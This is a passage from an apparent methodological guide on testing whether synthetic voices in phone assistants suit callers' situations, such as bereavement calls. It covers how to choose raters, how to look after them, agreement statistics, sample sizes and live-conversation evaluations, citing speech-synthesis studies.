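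Some products need more than a sentence of description. Raters may struggle to imagine a robot in the kitchen from text alone, and bringing them to a real one is expensive. Seebauer tested the same scenarios in virtual reality and in person, and the distributions of ratings for the different systems were equivalent in both settings. A phone assistant is simpler to present, since raters with headphones already listen roughly as a caller would.

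### Why context raised scores at Google but exposed a gap at Sesame

Sesame's test seems to contradict the Google result. Raters used a seven-point preference scale to compare speech from Sesame's own model with human recordings from Expresso, a collection of expressive speech. Unlike the Google system, Sesame's model uses the earlier conversation when generating a reply. Iribe and Kumar report two studies, with 80 paid raters who judged about 15 pairs each. Raters had no clear preference between the generated and human versions without context, but consistently favoured the human one when given 90 seconds of conversation.

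Here too, raters with and without context answered different questions. Raters without context chose the version that felt "more like human speech", and raters with context chose the "more appropriate continuation of the conversation".

| What raters received | "More like human speech" | "More appropriate continuation" |
|---|---|---|
| No context | No clear preference | Not asked: there was nothing to continue |
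| 90 seconds of audio and text | **Missing** | Clear preference for the human recording |

There was no condition in which raters heard the conversation and said which version was more like human speech. If they still had no preference, the change of question would be enough to explain the result. If they favoured the human recording, the context itself would have revealed a difference. The first outcome is quite possible, because O'Mahony and colleagues found that context did not change naturalness ratings.

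Iribe and Kumar conclude that a gap remains between generated and human prosody in conversation. They may well be right, but the human recording probably had another advantage. If the context audio came from the same Expresso recordings, the original continuation would have matched the context's speaker, microphone and room exactly. Raters could then have preferred it for its sound as well as its prosody, which is the quality matching that Clark and colleagues proposed. To check this, Sesame could have added a human recording of the same words by the same speaker from a different conversation. If raters also preferred the original to that recording, sound quality would be an unlikely explanation.

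Sesame also ran the test itself and chose the model, the material and the questions. Its finding that raters had no clear preference without context is good publicity for the company and needs independent replication. The finding with context is less flattering and so somewhat easier to trust, although it also supports Sesame's argument that ordinary speech tests no longer distinguish between good systems.

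Google's raters scored one recording at a time while Sesame's compared two, which helps reconcile the studies' apparently conflicting results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human reply and a synthetic reply both score 4.0 when heard alone. Hearing the caller adds 0.5 to each because the words now make sense, but the synthetic reply loses 0.3 because its delivery fits the call poorly. The scores become 4.5 and 4.2. Someone who tested only the synthetic reply would correctly report that context raised its score by 0.2, and someone who compared the two would correctly report that context exposed a gap of 0.3.

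Clark and colleagues' news results also resemble Sesame's when the comparison is similar. After a human-recorded sentence, human speech got the highest average in the experiment and synthetic speech got the lowest, so the gap was wider than without context. The gap didn't widen in the dialogues, since human turns scored about the same with context as without it, and synthetic turns scored no lower. Context raised the scores of synthetic speech most clearly when the context was also synthetic, which will rarely be the case for developers of phone assistants.

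### A procedure

For the bereavement test, the tester could work through these steps:

1. Show all raters the same framing: "You will hear calls to a bank. The callers are people, and an automated assistant answers them."
2. Have an actor record the caller, and use the same recording before every system's reply. Start at the turn that determines the tone, and put anything essential from earlier in a line of text.
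3. Join the caller's turn and the reply in one audio file, with the same pause for every system unless timing is part of the claim. Unlock the rating scale only when the file has finished playing.
4. Add human replies to the same caller, without labelling them. The actors should hear the caller's recording before they answer.
5. Ask how well the assistant's way of speaking suits what the caller has said. If the choice is between two versions of a reply, play the caller once and then both versions in random order.
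6. If the budget allows, repeat O'Mahony and colleagues' three groups: naturalness alone, naturalness in context, and fit in context. Comparing the two naturalness groups shows the effect of the context, and comparing the two groups with context shows the effect of the question.
7. Publish the framing, the context recordings and the exact question with the scores. Edlund and colleagues' framing study recommends that nobody report a TTS evaluation without the framing.

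The tester also has to check that raters took in the context, because someone who ignores the caller can still give believable ratings based on how pleasant the voice is. A short comprehension question will catch most of them:

**What had the caller just told the assistant?**

- A parent had died
- She was having a baby
- She had moved house
- She could smell gas

"Thank you for telling me" could follow any of the four answers, so raters can't work out the right one from the reply. The question should appear after the rating, when raters can no longer replay the recording. It should also follow only some items, in no obvious pattern, so that raters have to listen to every caller but the test doesn't take much longer.

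With six of these questions, the tester might require at least five correct answers. Someone who guesses every answer has about a 1 in 200 chance of passing. A careful rater who gets each question right 95% of the time has about a 97% chance. The tester should fix this rule before she sees any ratings, and report how many people it excluded.

The question only covers what the caller said. Where the caller's tone matters, as in "I got my results this morning", the tester can ask whether the caller sounded relieved or worried, provided nearly everyone in a small pilot gave the same answer. If many otherwise careful raters get the same item wrong, the recording of the caller is probably unclear, and the tester should replace it instead of excluding the raters.

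## Choosing raters and analysing their disagreement

A comprehension question can check whether raters understood what the caller said, but not whether their opinions are the ones the developer needs. Forty attentive students might agree that a hushed "Thank you for telling me" suits a bereaved caller, while people who have made that call might find it cloying. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* distinguishes reliability, which is how consistently raters apply a scheme, from authority, which is the choice of whose judgement defines success. Testers cannot use a reliability statistic to make that choice.

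### Who should judge

| Raters | Claims their ratings can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | The general public finds the delivery suitable | Many have never made such a call, and some rush |
| Likely users, such as the bank's customers | The product's ordinary callers find it suitable | Few have made the most sensitive calls |
| People who have lived through the situation | Bereaved or distressed callers find it suitable | They are harder to recruit, and the recordings may upset them |
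| Professionals, such as nurses and crisis counsellors | The delivery follows good practice and is unlikely to do harm | They may judge by their training, not by what callers feel |

*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) describes people who use a synthetic voice as their own. Outside listeners can't replace these users as raters, because they hear the voice as a stranger's, so it can score well and still feel wrong to its user. The problem is weaker for the bereaved caller, who only has to listen to the assistant, but she still knows things about the situation that an outsider has to guess.

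Professionals seem the right people to judge whether a reply could do harm, for instance by sounding alarmed when a caller discloses self-harm, but it is less clear that they should judge what callers prefer. Wester and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge offers only indirect evidence on this, since its experts were speech researchers rather than nurses. As the analysis included more of the 52 experts, their ratings separated many pairs of systems on naturalness, but their ranking for similarity to the original speaker matched the overall ranking less well than the rankings from paid listeners or volunteers did.

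Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), six people with psychology degrees rated recordings for 40 emotions, and their reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was only 0.14 out of a maximum of 1. In *VoiceNet* (2026), three experts judged whether a given emotion was present in a recording, and all three agreed on 32.7% of items, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

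Training can produce much higher agreement. In *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts*, 18 graduate students with backgrounds in speech emotion research rated how well lines from Mandarin audiobooks suited the story. They had a written description for each score band, and the researchers gave them central feedback on a shared 14.8-minute set of recordings. Their intraclass correlation on that set was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement may be lower on the rest of the 16.1 hours, because the students had received feedback on the shared set. The result also shows that the students had learned one standard, which drew on principles of Chinese broadcasting, but it doesn't show that listeners in general share that standard. Heavy training helps raters apply a company's own style guide, but it is a poor way to find out what untrained callers think.

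A tester with a limited budget can combine groups of raters. For example, crowd workers could rate all the items, and people who have been bereaved could rate a random quarter of them. If the second group rejects replies that the first group accepts, even a large number of crowd ratings can't support a claim about bereaved callers.

### Imagining the call or overhearing it

Given the instruction suggested earlier, "You will hear a caller and then an assistant's reply", the rater listens as if overhearing a call and judges whether the assistant treats another person properly. If the tester instead wrote "Imagine that you have just said this to your bank", the rater would judge how the reply might feel to receive.

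The answers could easily differ. Someone overhearing the call may want the assistant to show sympathy, while a caller who has already notified five companies that day may want a calm, efficient voice. Conversely, a slight briskness that an outsider barely notices might hurt the caller. A tester can investigate which happens more often by giving each instruction to half of the raters.

Imagining has practical limits. A rater who hears an actor crying will find it hard to pretend that the voice is hers, and if the tester replaces the audio with text, she has to supply the tone herself. Someone who has never been bereaved can only guess at the feeling. Overhearing therefore suits professionals who are judging conduct, and imagining suits people who have been in the situation and can recall it, though neither is the same as receiving the reply on a call.

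### Looking after raters

The warning about death or self-harm has to appear in the recruitment notice, so that raters see it before they spend time on the task. It should name those subjects instead of using a phrase like "sensitive content". Raters who stop early should receive full pay, because otherwise the people most upset by the recordings have a financial reason to keep listening.

The tester can also limit how many distressing calls each rater hears. Forty consecutive calls about bereavement would be grim to listen to, and raters might stop reacting to them. Mixing in the contrasting callers, who have good or ordinary news, helps with both problems. A rater could hear eight sensitive calls in a session, with a break halfway.

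People with lived experience need more than this. A bereavement charity or patient group can help to recruit them, comment on the scripts and suggest how long to wait after a loss before inviting someone to take part. The tester needs to know only that a volunteer fits the group, so the screening question shouldn't ask what happened. Raters should have a named person to contact afterwards and details of a support service in their own country. An ethics committee, where one is available, should review the plan before recruitment. Counsellors and nurses deserve the same care, because such calls can still distress them even if they hear them at work.

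If the raters who found a reply most painful skip it, the remaining scores will be too high. The tester should report how many raters skipped each item and never count a skip as a 3.

### Same recordings, different winners

How researchers recruit raters can change which system scores highest. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) ran more than ten listening tests on the same 200 recordings, made up of 50 sentences each spoken by three TTS systems and a human. Nine people rated each recording from 1 to 5. The tests differed in where the raters came from, how the researchers screened them and what instructions they gave them. The table gives the average ratings from eight of the tests.

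| Raters and instruction | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, good work record | 3.70 | 3.61 | **3.74** | 3.74 |
| Mechanical Turk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | **3.96** | 4.16 |
| Mechanical Turk, living in the UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | **3.17** | 3.71 |
| Mechanical Turk, living in India | 3.58 | 3.62 | **4.10** | 4.15 |
| Prolific, living in the US | 2.81 | 3.02 | **3.12** | 4.12 |
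| Prolific, living in the US, English as first language | 3.06 | **3.23** | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| As above, told to judge distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | **3.98** | 4.57 |
| As above, told to consider fluency, prosody, distortion and noise | 2.96 | **3.10** | 2.95 | 3.89 |

Chiang and colleagues count at least three rankings of the three systems. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as the 0.01 between FastSpeech2 and VITS in the last row, but others would change a paper's conclusion. VITS tied with the human recordings when raters were required to have at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate, but raters in the UK scored it 0.54 points below the recordings. A developer who had used only the first group could have announced that VITS had reached human level.

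The listening test explains part of this. Chiang and colleagues gave 90 workers with good records ten pairs, each with a human recording and a synthetic one, and asked which was more natural. More than half showed no consistent preference for the human speech. Only 29 workers scored above 70%, and their ratings clearly separated all three systems. The screening may have tilted the result slightly by favouring workers who noticed FastSpeech2's faults, since four of the ten pairs contained FastSpeech2 and three contained each of the other two systems.

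The fifth and sixth rows may be the most worrying. Both tests used the same platform, country and question, and differed mainly in the first-language requirement and in which nine people took part. Yet the winner changed, and FastSpeech2's average rose by 0.25. Chiang and colleagues report confidence intervals only about 0.1 wide. They probably treated the 450 ratings of each system as independent, although those ratings came from nine people with their own habits and tastes.

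Chiang and colleagues don't say which ranking is right, and recommend only that authors report every detail. That is fair for naturalness in general, but someone testing appropriateness has a better basis for choosing raters, because the claim is about particular callers. If the assistant will serve customers in Leeds, the tester has a good reason to prefer British raters.

The same screening method would bias a test of appropriateness, because admitting only people who prefer the soft reply to the bright one decides the result in advance. Raters should have to show that they listened, for example by answering the comprehension questions, but they should not have to share the tester's taste.

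### Why raters disagree

Suppose 20 raters all give one reply a 3, while another reply gets ten 1s and ten 5s. Both average 3.0, but nobody rated the first reply poor (a 1 or a 2), while 50% rated the second one poor. The first reply needs some polish. The second pleases half its listeners and puts off the other half, so a developer needs to know why they disagree before she can tell whether a compromise would help.

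Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) point out in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* that the same average strength of emotion in a text can come from general agreement on a moderate level or from a split between raters who see none and raters who see a lot. In three collections of emotion labels, they found that similar amounts of disagreement could come from quite different rater behaviour. Four causes of disagreement are worth separating in listening tests.

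Inattention is the easiest source of disagreement to detect. Careless raters fail comprehension questions, give every item the same score, or contradict themselves when an item is repeated. But removing bad data may not remove much of the disagreement. The 829 listeners in *Label Authority*, who chose among seven emotions for acted Italian speech, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.476. Excluding the ratings that listeners had flagged for poor audio raised it to 0.501.

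Raters also differ in how strictly they use the scale. One gives a 5 to anything without a fault, while another never gives a 5. In *Beyond Prompt Adherence* (2026), pairs of raters who judged voices on five-point scales gave exactly the same score between 22% and 41% of the time, depending on the quality being rated, and were within one point of each other between 64% and 84% of the time. Even two people who chose scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. A tester can check whether strictness explains the disagreement by subtracting each rater's average from their scores. If the raters then mostly agree about which replies are better, they differed mainly in strictness.

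Some raters tend to choose more emotion labels than others, and instructions don't completely remove this tendency. In one of Öhman and colleagues' collections, most raters chose about as many labels per text as others who read the same texts, but one chose nearly two more per text.

An ambiguous context, such as "I got my results this morning", causes disagreement that comes from the test item rather than the raters. If raters disagree about how the caller felt, the recording should be replaced or given a line of explanation. If they agree about the caller's feelings but still disagree about the reply, something other than the ambiguous context is the cause.

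The remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference in norms. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026) had ten Chinese, ten Indonesian and ten Japanese participants adjust how positive and how energetic a synthetic American English voice sounded, until it expressed each of seven emotions as they thought it should. Japanese participants tended to choose less energy for negative emotions. When participants then compared speech made with each group's average settings, they chose their own group's version 65% (Chinese), 67% (Japanese) and 70% (Indonesian) of the time.

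Zhou and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the groups were small. Participants also judged how well a voice expressed a named emotion, not whether it suited a caller. Still, the results are a plausible warning that a restrained voice on a bereavement line might sound respectful to one group and cold to another. The differences weren't only between cultures. Participants who compared speech made with their personal settings against a standard version based on US recordings preferred their own 76% of the time.

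These studies provide little evidence about age or experience, so a tester who expects older or bereaved callers to want something different would need to recruit enough of them to find out.

Repeating a few items in a second session a week later can show whether raters disagree because of settled opinions or carelessness. If the raters who gave 1s and the raters who gave 5s all give the same scores again, they hold different views. If their scores scatter, the split was mostly noise. *EmoNet-Voice* attributes its reliability of 0.14 to the complexity of emotion and not to poor annotation. That may be true, but the statistic can't distinguish between those explanations, and repeated ratings could have helped.

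The 2025 dissertation *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* argues that majority voting discards useful differences in perception. In *Label Authority*, the most common answer among five listeners matched the actor's intended emotion for 79.1% of recordings, but individual listeners matched it only 66.4% of the time. The individual rate is more relevant to a phone call, where the caller listens alone.

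### What agreement statistics measure

Krippendorff's alpha compares how far apart raters are on the same item with how far apart two ratings from anywhere in the test would be:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The tester has to report how she measured the distance between ratings, because alpha can count a 1 and a 5 as further apart than a 4 and a 5, or count all differences equally. The ordinal version usually makes more sense for a five-point scale.

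The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the ratings of one assistant vary for three reasons. Some replies are better than others (a variance of 0.25), some raters are more generous than others (0.16), and the remaining 0.64 covers everything else, including individual tastes and carelessness. The ICC for a single rater is the share that comes from the replies:

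0.25 / (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.64) = 0.24

Alpha with squared differences would be about the same here. One rater's score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a reply. But if 30 raters judge each reply, their individual differences mostly average out, and the ICC for the panel's average is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.80/30) = 0.90. Authors can truthfully report either the single-rater ICC or the panel ICC for the same data, so readers have to check which one a paper gives.

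Both statistics also depend on the items. If the tester adds enough plainly unsuitable replies to raise the variance between replies from 0.25 to 1.00, the single-rater ICC rises from 0.24 to 0.56, although the raters behave exactly as before. If every reply is good and raters give 4s and 5s with no pattern, alpha will be close to 0 even though all the ratings are high.

In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), two raters judged whether a speaker's voice matched her words.

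| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woszczyk and colleagues | 150 crowd workers | Fit to five roles: synthetic speech | Alpha 0.20 |
| Woszczyk and colleagues | The same | Fit to five roles: reference recordings | Alpha 0.44 |
| *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation* | Two raters | Whether voice and words match, in three collections | Alpha 0.42 to 0.46 |
| *Beyond Naturalness* | Three linguists | Whether the emotional tone suits the words | Alpha 0.60 |
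| *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* | 18 trained students | Fit to the story | Single-rater ICC 0.87 |

Woszczyk and colleagues conclude from their low figures that appropriateness is highly subjective. It probably is, but all five of their systems were good, and a narrow range of quality lowers alpha by itself. *Beyond Naturalness* used recordings that tended to raise it. They included deliberate mismatches between tone and words, and when the researchers cut the set to equal numbers of good and bad recordings, they gave priority to those on which the linguists had agreed. Only 46 recordings were left, so the 95% interval for the 0.60 runs from 0.40 to 0.77. The rise in agreement down the table therefore reflects a combination of training, easier questions and the choice of recordings.

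The choice of items affects how much raters appear to agree. In a study by Öhman and colleagues, three people labelled the emotions in passages from a novel, but one of them labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. When the researchers compared labels on those 184 alone, her agreement with each of the others rose roughly fivefold. The agreement score between the other two also rose, from 0.38 to 0.49, so the 184 were probably easier passages. Similarly, a tester who drops the items that raters skipped is measuring agreement on a different set of items from the full test.

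An ordinal mixed model can compare systems and help explain why raters disagree, which neither alpha nor the ICC can do. It assumes that each rater has an underlying impression of how well a reply fits, and that cut-off points turn this impression into a score from 1 to 5. The analyst doesn't have to assume that the steps between scores are equal. The model estimates the effect of the system while allowing for differences in how strict the raters are and how hard the items are.

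For example, suppose impressions of a reply follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 1.5 above the cut-off between a 2 and a 3. The model predicts that about 7% of ratings will be 1s or 2s, rising to about 16% for a strict rater whose impressions are all 0.5 lower. The analyst can also add the rater's group to the model to estimate whether bereaved raters judge one system more harshly than crowd workers do.

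The model has limits that don't show in its output. It fits one bell curve per reply, which assumes that most ratings cluster together, so it describes the ten 1s and ten 5s badly. It also usually assumes that all raters share the same cut-off points, apart from an overall shift. Unless the tester recruited the groups in comparable ways, a difference between them may come from headphones, age or pay as easily as from norms. Plotting the raw ratings for each item before fitting the model is a simple safeguard.

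### How many raters and how many items

Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each average, and considerably more of both for crowdsourced tests. They based this advice on repeated samples of the Blizzard ratings. With 30 of the 50 paid listeners, who had worked in soundproof booths, the ranking of the systems on naturalness correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from all the listeners. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the smaller samples were part of the full data. Ratings from online volunteers showed the fewest significant differences on naturalness, perhaps because of poor equipment.

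Those minimums are sensible, but the number of different items also matters. Wester and colleagues found that scores shifted substantially between groups of listeners who heard different sentences. Deliveries may vary even more than sentences, since an assistant can handle one bereavement call well and the next badly.

The variances from the invented test show how this works. The standard error is roughly how far the average would typically move if the tester repeated the test with new items and new raters:

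standard error = √(0.25 / items + 0.16 / raters + 0.64 / ratings)

| Items | Raters | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30, each judging every item | 600 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 300, each judging every item | 6,000 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 30, each judging every item | 3,000 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 150, each judging 20 items | 3,000 | 0.06 |

Using ten times as many raters reduces the error only from 0.14 to 0.11. With 20 items, no number of raters could get it below 0.11, because they would all be judging the same small sample of the assistant's behaviour. Going from 20 items to 100 helps more and costs half as much as adding the 270 raters. The design in the last row is better still, and no rater has to listen to 100 calls, which also matters for their welfare.

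A test can meet the 150-rating minimum and still be imprecise. By the same formula, the standard error is 0.24 if 30 raters all hear the same five replies, but 0.12 if the tester spreads the 150 ratings evenly over 50 replies.

Treating the 600 ratings in the first row as independent would give a standard error of √(1.05/600), or 0.04, which is less than a third of the correct value and would make many chance differences look significant. A comparison of two systems is usually more precise than these figures indicate if the same raters judge both systems' replies to the same callers, because a strict rater or a difficult caller affects both scores. Testers can estimate the variances for their own material from a pilot with perhaps 20 items and 20 raters.

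### When no item fails

A bereavement line may need to rule out even rare failures. To count them, the tester has to define a failure in advance, for example as a reply that at least 30% of raters score 1 or 2. Under a majority rule, a reply that offended four listeners in ten would still pass.

If 60 independent items produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. An assistant that failed on 5% of calls would get through 60 without a failure about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). With no failures, the upper limit of the 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, here 3/60. On a line that takes 1,000 such calls a month, 5% is 50 callers. If one of the 60 items fails, the upper limit is about 8%.

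Adding more raters doesn't change this. Thirty people judging 60 replies provide 1,800 ratings, but the assistant had only 60 chances to fail. The items also have to be independent. If the tester made all 60 from six scripts, each read by ten actors, and the assistant always responds to a given script in the same way, it had only six chances to fail and the upper limit is about 39%.

Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 items without a failure. Having the full panel rate every item would be expensive, so a few raters could hear all 300 and send the full panel any reply that at least one of them scored 1 or 2. The small group will miss some failures, and the tester can estimate how many by also sending the panel a random sample of the remaining replies. The resulting limit applies only to calls like the ones in the test. If all the test callers spoke clearly and calmly, the limit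 doesn't cover callers who are sobbing.

### What to report besides the mean

The invented results below are for one utterance, a hushed "Thank you for telling me" spoken after a caller reports a death. Each group has 30 raters.

| Rater group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Share of 1s and 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 4.2 | 3% |
| Bereaved in the past two years | 4 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3.2 | 37% |
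| Bereavement counsellors | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 3.6 | 17% |
| All raters | 5 | 12 | 15 | 33 | 25 | 3.7 | 19% |

A developer who recruited only crowd workers would have reported a mean of 4.2 and seen no problem. The combined mean of 3.7 isn't much better, because it depends on how many people the tester recruited from each group. The second row is the relevant one for a claim about bereaved callers, and its full distribution shows that their ratings are spread across the scale. Before changing the voice, the developer should read those raters' answers to the follow-up question about what went wrong.

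Every test of appropriateness should report the mean rating, the distribution of ratings, the share rated unacceptable and the results by rater group. Shares need confidence intervals because, with 30 raters, an observed share of 37% could reflect a true share between about 22% and 54%. The tester should also specify the groups before collecting data, because someone who compares ten groups afterwards will probably find a difference by chance.

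Readers also need to know who the raters were, which published papers often leave out. Of the 80 papers from Interspeech 2022 that Chiang and colleagues checked, 62 didn't name the recruitment platform and 68 didn't explain how they screened raters or handled invalid answers. Only nine gave the raters' location. For sensitive calls, the report should also include whether raters had experience of the situation, whether they imagined being the caller or overheard the call, and how many skipped items or left early. Publishing individual ratings under anonymous rater numbers lets other people check whether raters disagreed about a reply between groups or only within them. If a group is small enough for someone to recognise its members, the tester should publish only the group's totals.

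## Testing speech during a live conversation

In most listening tests, even a rater who has lost a parent is overhearing somebody else's call. She has nothing at stake. If the assistant sounds brusque, she gives it a 2 and moves on, whereas a real caller might hang up before the account is closed. She also has to guess what the caller wanted from the assistant, because she didn't choose the caller's words. And she usually hears a single reply, so she may miss problems that develop gradually. For example, a hushed voice may suit the news of the death but become hard to bear by the sixth question about account numbers.

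Callers also react to how the system speaks. If the first reply sounds too cheerful, the caller may turn curt, and the next reply then has to suit a curt caller. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which covers systems that can listen and speak at the same time, lists the lack of such reactions as a gap in fixed test sets, where the caller's next line stays the same whatever the system does.

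In a live test, a person talks to the system and then judges it. Developers of automatic benchmarks use "live" more loosely. *InteractionBench* (2026) counts a test as live if the system receives the user's audio in real time, but most of these benchmarks synthesise that audio, and they mainly score mechanics such as turn-taking.

### Three voices in a guessing game

In *Contextual Interactive Evaluation of TTS Models in Dialogue Systems*, Wang, Székely and Gustafson (2024) had 21 English speakers play a version of Twenty Questions with a spoken dialogue system. One side thought of an animal, and the other had ten yes-or-no questions to identify it. Google's software transcribed the player's speech, GPT-4 wrote the replies, and one of three synthesisers spoke them. The researchers had trained all three on recordings of the same American man, so the voices differed little in timbre.

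Two of the synthesisers, Tacotron2 and Matcha-TTS, always spoke in a style closer to reading than to conversation. The third, a modified Tacotron2, changed its style according to how the game was going. Its speech became faster, higher-pitched and more enthusiastic after a run of correct guesses, and slightly calmer after wrong ones. It also used a fast, low-pitched voice, as if talking to itself, for the filler phrases that covered the wait for GPT-4's responses.

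After a practice game, each participant played four games with each voice in randomised order, taking turns as guesser. Participants didn't know that only the synthesiser changed. They filled in a questionnaire after each voice. At the end, an interviewer asked them whether the three systems were the same or different and which one they would choose for more games.

More participants chose the adaptive voice than any other answer, and "no preference" came second. Five described the adaptive voice as "human-like" without prompting. Most of those who preferred it said they heard no difference between the other two. The questionnaire results were very different. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if there were no real ones. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

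| Questionnaire item | Differences between voices (p) | Differences between participants (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 0.285 | Below 0.001 |
| Animacy | 0.870 | 0.006 |
| Likeability | 0.146 | Below 0.001 |
| Perceived intelligence | **0.024** | Below 0.001 |
| Perceived safety | 0.843 | 0.044 |
| Naturalness | 0.308 | 0.019 |
| Intelligibility | 0.972 | 0.038 |
| Appropriateness of prosody | 0.407 | 0.005 |

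The voices differed significantly only on perceived intelligence, where both versions of Tacotron2 scored higher than Matcha-TTS, although GPT-4 wrote the replies for all three. This difference may well be due to chance, because with eight independent items the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 34% (1 − 0.95^8) even if the voices don't differ at all. The voices did not differ significantly on the item closest to appropriateness.

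### Why the preference and the ratings diverged

Wang and colleagues conclude that questionnaires may not be effective here, citing differences between participants. But each participant rated all three voices and the analysis accounted for how strictly each person rated, so those differences don't explain much by themselves. The small sample probably matters more. If the difference between one person's ratings of two voices has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference over 21 people has a standard error of 1/√21, or about 0.22. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.6 points. If the adaptive voice were only 0.3 points more appropriate, the questionnaire would most likely have missed it.

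In the interview, participants could also compare all three voices directly, whereas they had rated the first voice before hearing the others.

The two instruments also measured different things. An opponent that sounds excited when the guesses are going well may be more fun to play with, even if people wouldn't rate its prosody as more appropriate. Asking whether the systems were the same or different may also have prompted people to look for a difference just before they chose.

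The preference is only moderately strong evidence. Wang and colleagues call it significant in their conclusion but report no statistical test for it, and with 21 people, a few votes make a difference. People may also have preferred the adaptive voice because it was more conversational throughout, rather than because it followed the game. A fourth condition could have separated these explanations by having the same lively voice rise and fall with the score of somebody else's game, the live equivalent of a mismatched item. The full-duplex survey found no public benchmark with a controlled test of this kind, which would show whether a system's behaviour during a turn responds to the user or follows a fixed schedule.

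Technical faults added noise to the ratings. About a fifth of the interactions had problems with speech recognition, turn-taking or GPT-4's answers, and several participants said that such failures had influenced how they rated the speech. On a bereavement line, callers could easily mistake these faults for a problem with the assistant's tone. If the assistant interrupts them, they will probably find it cold, even if its voice is gentle.

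A tester can remove some of this noise by having users hold a button while speaking, as *EmojiVoice* did in its live storytelling game, so that the system does not have to detect when they have finished. This is reasonable when the claim is only about tone, but it also removes some of the pressure of a real call. Otherwise, the tester can log every recognition error and interruption, and report the results with and without the affected sessions.

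Wang and colleagues also checked whether participants' own speech changed with the voice they were talking to, since a behavioural measure would avoid questionnaires. Of the five measures, only average pitch changed with the voice, with people speaking about 12 Hz lower to plain Tacotron2. Their reply times changed across the three sessions, presumably because they were getting used to the system.

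### The avatar experiment

Listeners can also miss differences in a live test that they hear clearly on headphones. In *Beyond the Listening Test*, Mendelson and Aylett (2017) compared natural speech and two older kinds of synthesis, each in a neutral and an expressive version. In one study, participants heard the six voices in an ordinary audio-only test. In the other, participants had a complex interaction with an avatar. The dialogue seems to have been controlled, with a person choosing among lines that the researchers had synthesised beforehand.

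| | Audio-only test | Interaction with the avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Natural speech first, then the two kinds of synthesis | Same order, smaller differences |
| Expressivity | Clearly distinguishable | Not distinguishable |

Participants' thoughts and feelings about the interaction didn't correlate significantly with the voice either. Mendelson and Aylett offer two explanations. People in a conversation generally hear only one voice, so they have nothing to compare it with, and the content of a complex interaction may interfere with how they perceive the voice.

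This result could mean that the live test failed, or that the audio-only test exaggerates differences that callers wouldn't notice. The second reading is somewhat plausible, because real callers don't hear six voices in a row. However, participants rated how expressive a voice was, not whether it suited what they had just said. Someone absorbed in a conversation might not notice that a voice is livelier than average, but still be hurt when it responds cheerfully to news of a death. Neither this experiment nor the guessing game included a delivery that was plainly wrong for the moment, so neither shows whether participants would have noticed one.

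Testing with many users can make up for some of the noise in their ratings. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with Gunrock, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, in which 5,000 users each talked to one of four versions and gave the highest ratings to those with interjections and fillers. Few developers have that many users available for a test, and none should use this method to find out which voice upsets bereaved users.

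### Pressing a button when something sounds wrong

A rating at the end of a call doesn't show where the tone went wrong. In the audience response method, which probably came from film and television research, listeners press a button whenever they hear something they dislike. The analyst then looks for moments when many people pressed it.

Tånnander, Edlund and Gustafson (2024) tested the method on three kinds of material in *Revisiting Three Text-to-Speech Synthesis Experiments with a Web-Based Audience Response System*, with 32 employees of a Swedish government agency in each experiment. To find the peaks, they spread each click over a short curve about as long as a syllable and combined the listeners' curves, weighting each listener equally so a few frequent clickers couldn't dominate. A second curve, based on the median listener, filtered out peaks that came from only one or two people.

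The method worked well on informative texts of about three minutes. Listeners clicked a median of 24 times for an older voice assembled from recorded fragments and 7 times for a neural one. They found the errors the researchers planted as a check, such as a repeated syllable. For the older voice, 48% of the reliable peaks in clicking followed an audible join between fragments and 36% followed odd prosody.

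The clicking method worked badly when the fault was spread over the whole recording. One of eight versions of a slow reading had far too long pauses at commas and full stops. Listeners in an earlier rating study had ranked it last, but it came second best by number of clicks, apparently because people didn't click repeatedly during a silence. When the sentences were played separately, listeners waited for the pause after each one before clicking, so the clicks didn't show where the problem was.

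For the bereavement line, the button should therefore help with a call in which the assistant is gentle for two minutes and then says "Great, that's all done!" It will help less if the voice is slightly too bright throughout, since people may click once and then put up with it. Bailly and colleagues instead describe a slider that raters move continuously, which suits a fault that builds up slowly.

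Asking listeners to "click when you dislike something" would also collect complaints about the bank's procedures, so a better instruction is "click when the assistant's tone stops suiting the caller". The analyst also has to look a little before each peak in clicks, because listeners take at least half a second on average to react to a simple beep and will take longer to judge a tone.

A caller can't easily click to mark mistakes while she is talking, and watching for them would make her a rater again. It makes more sense for her to replay the recording afterwards and click at each mistake, while outside listeners do the same separately.

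### Conversations about emotional matters

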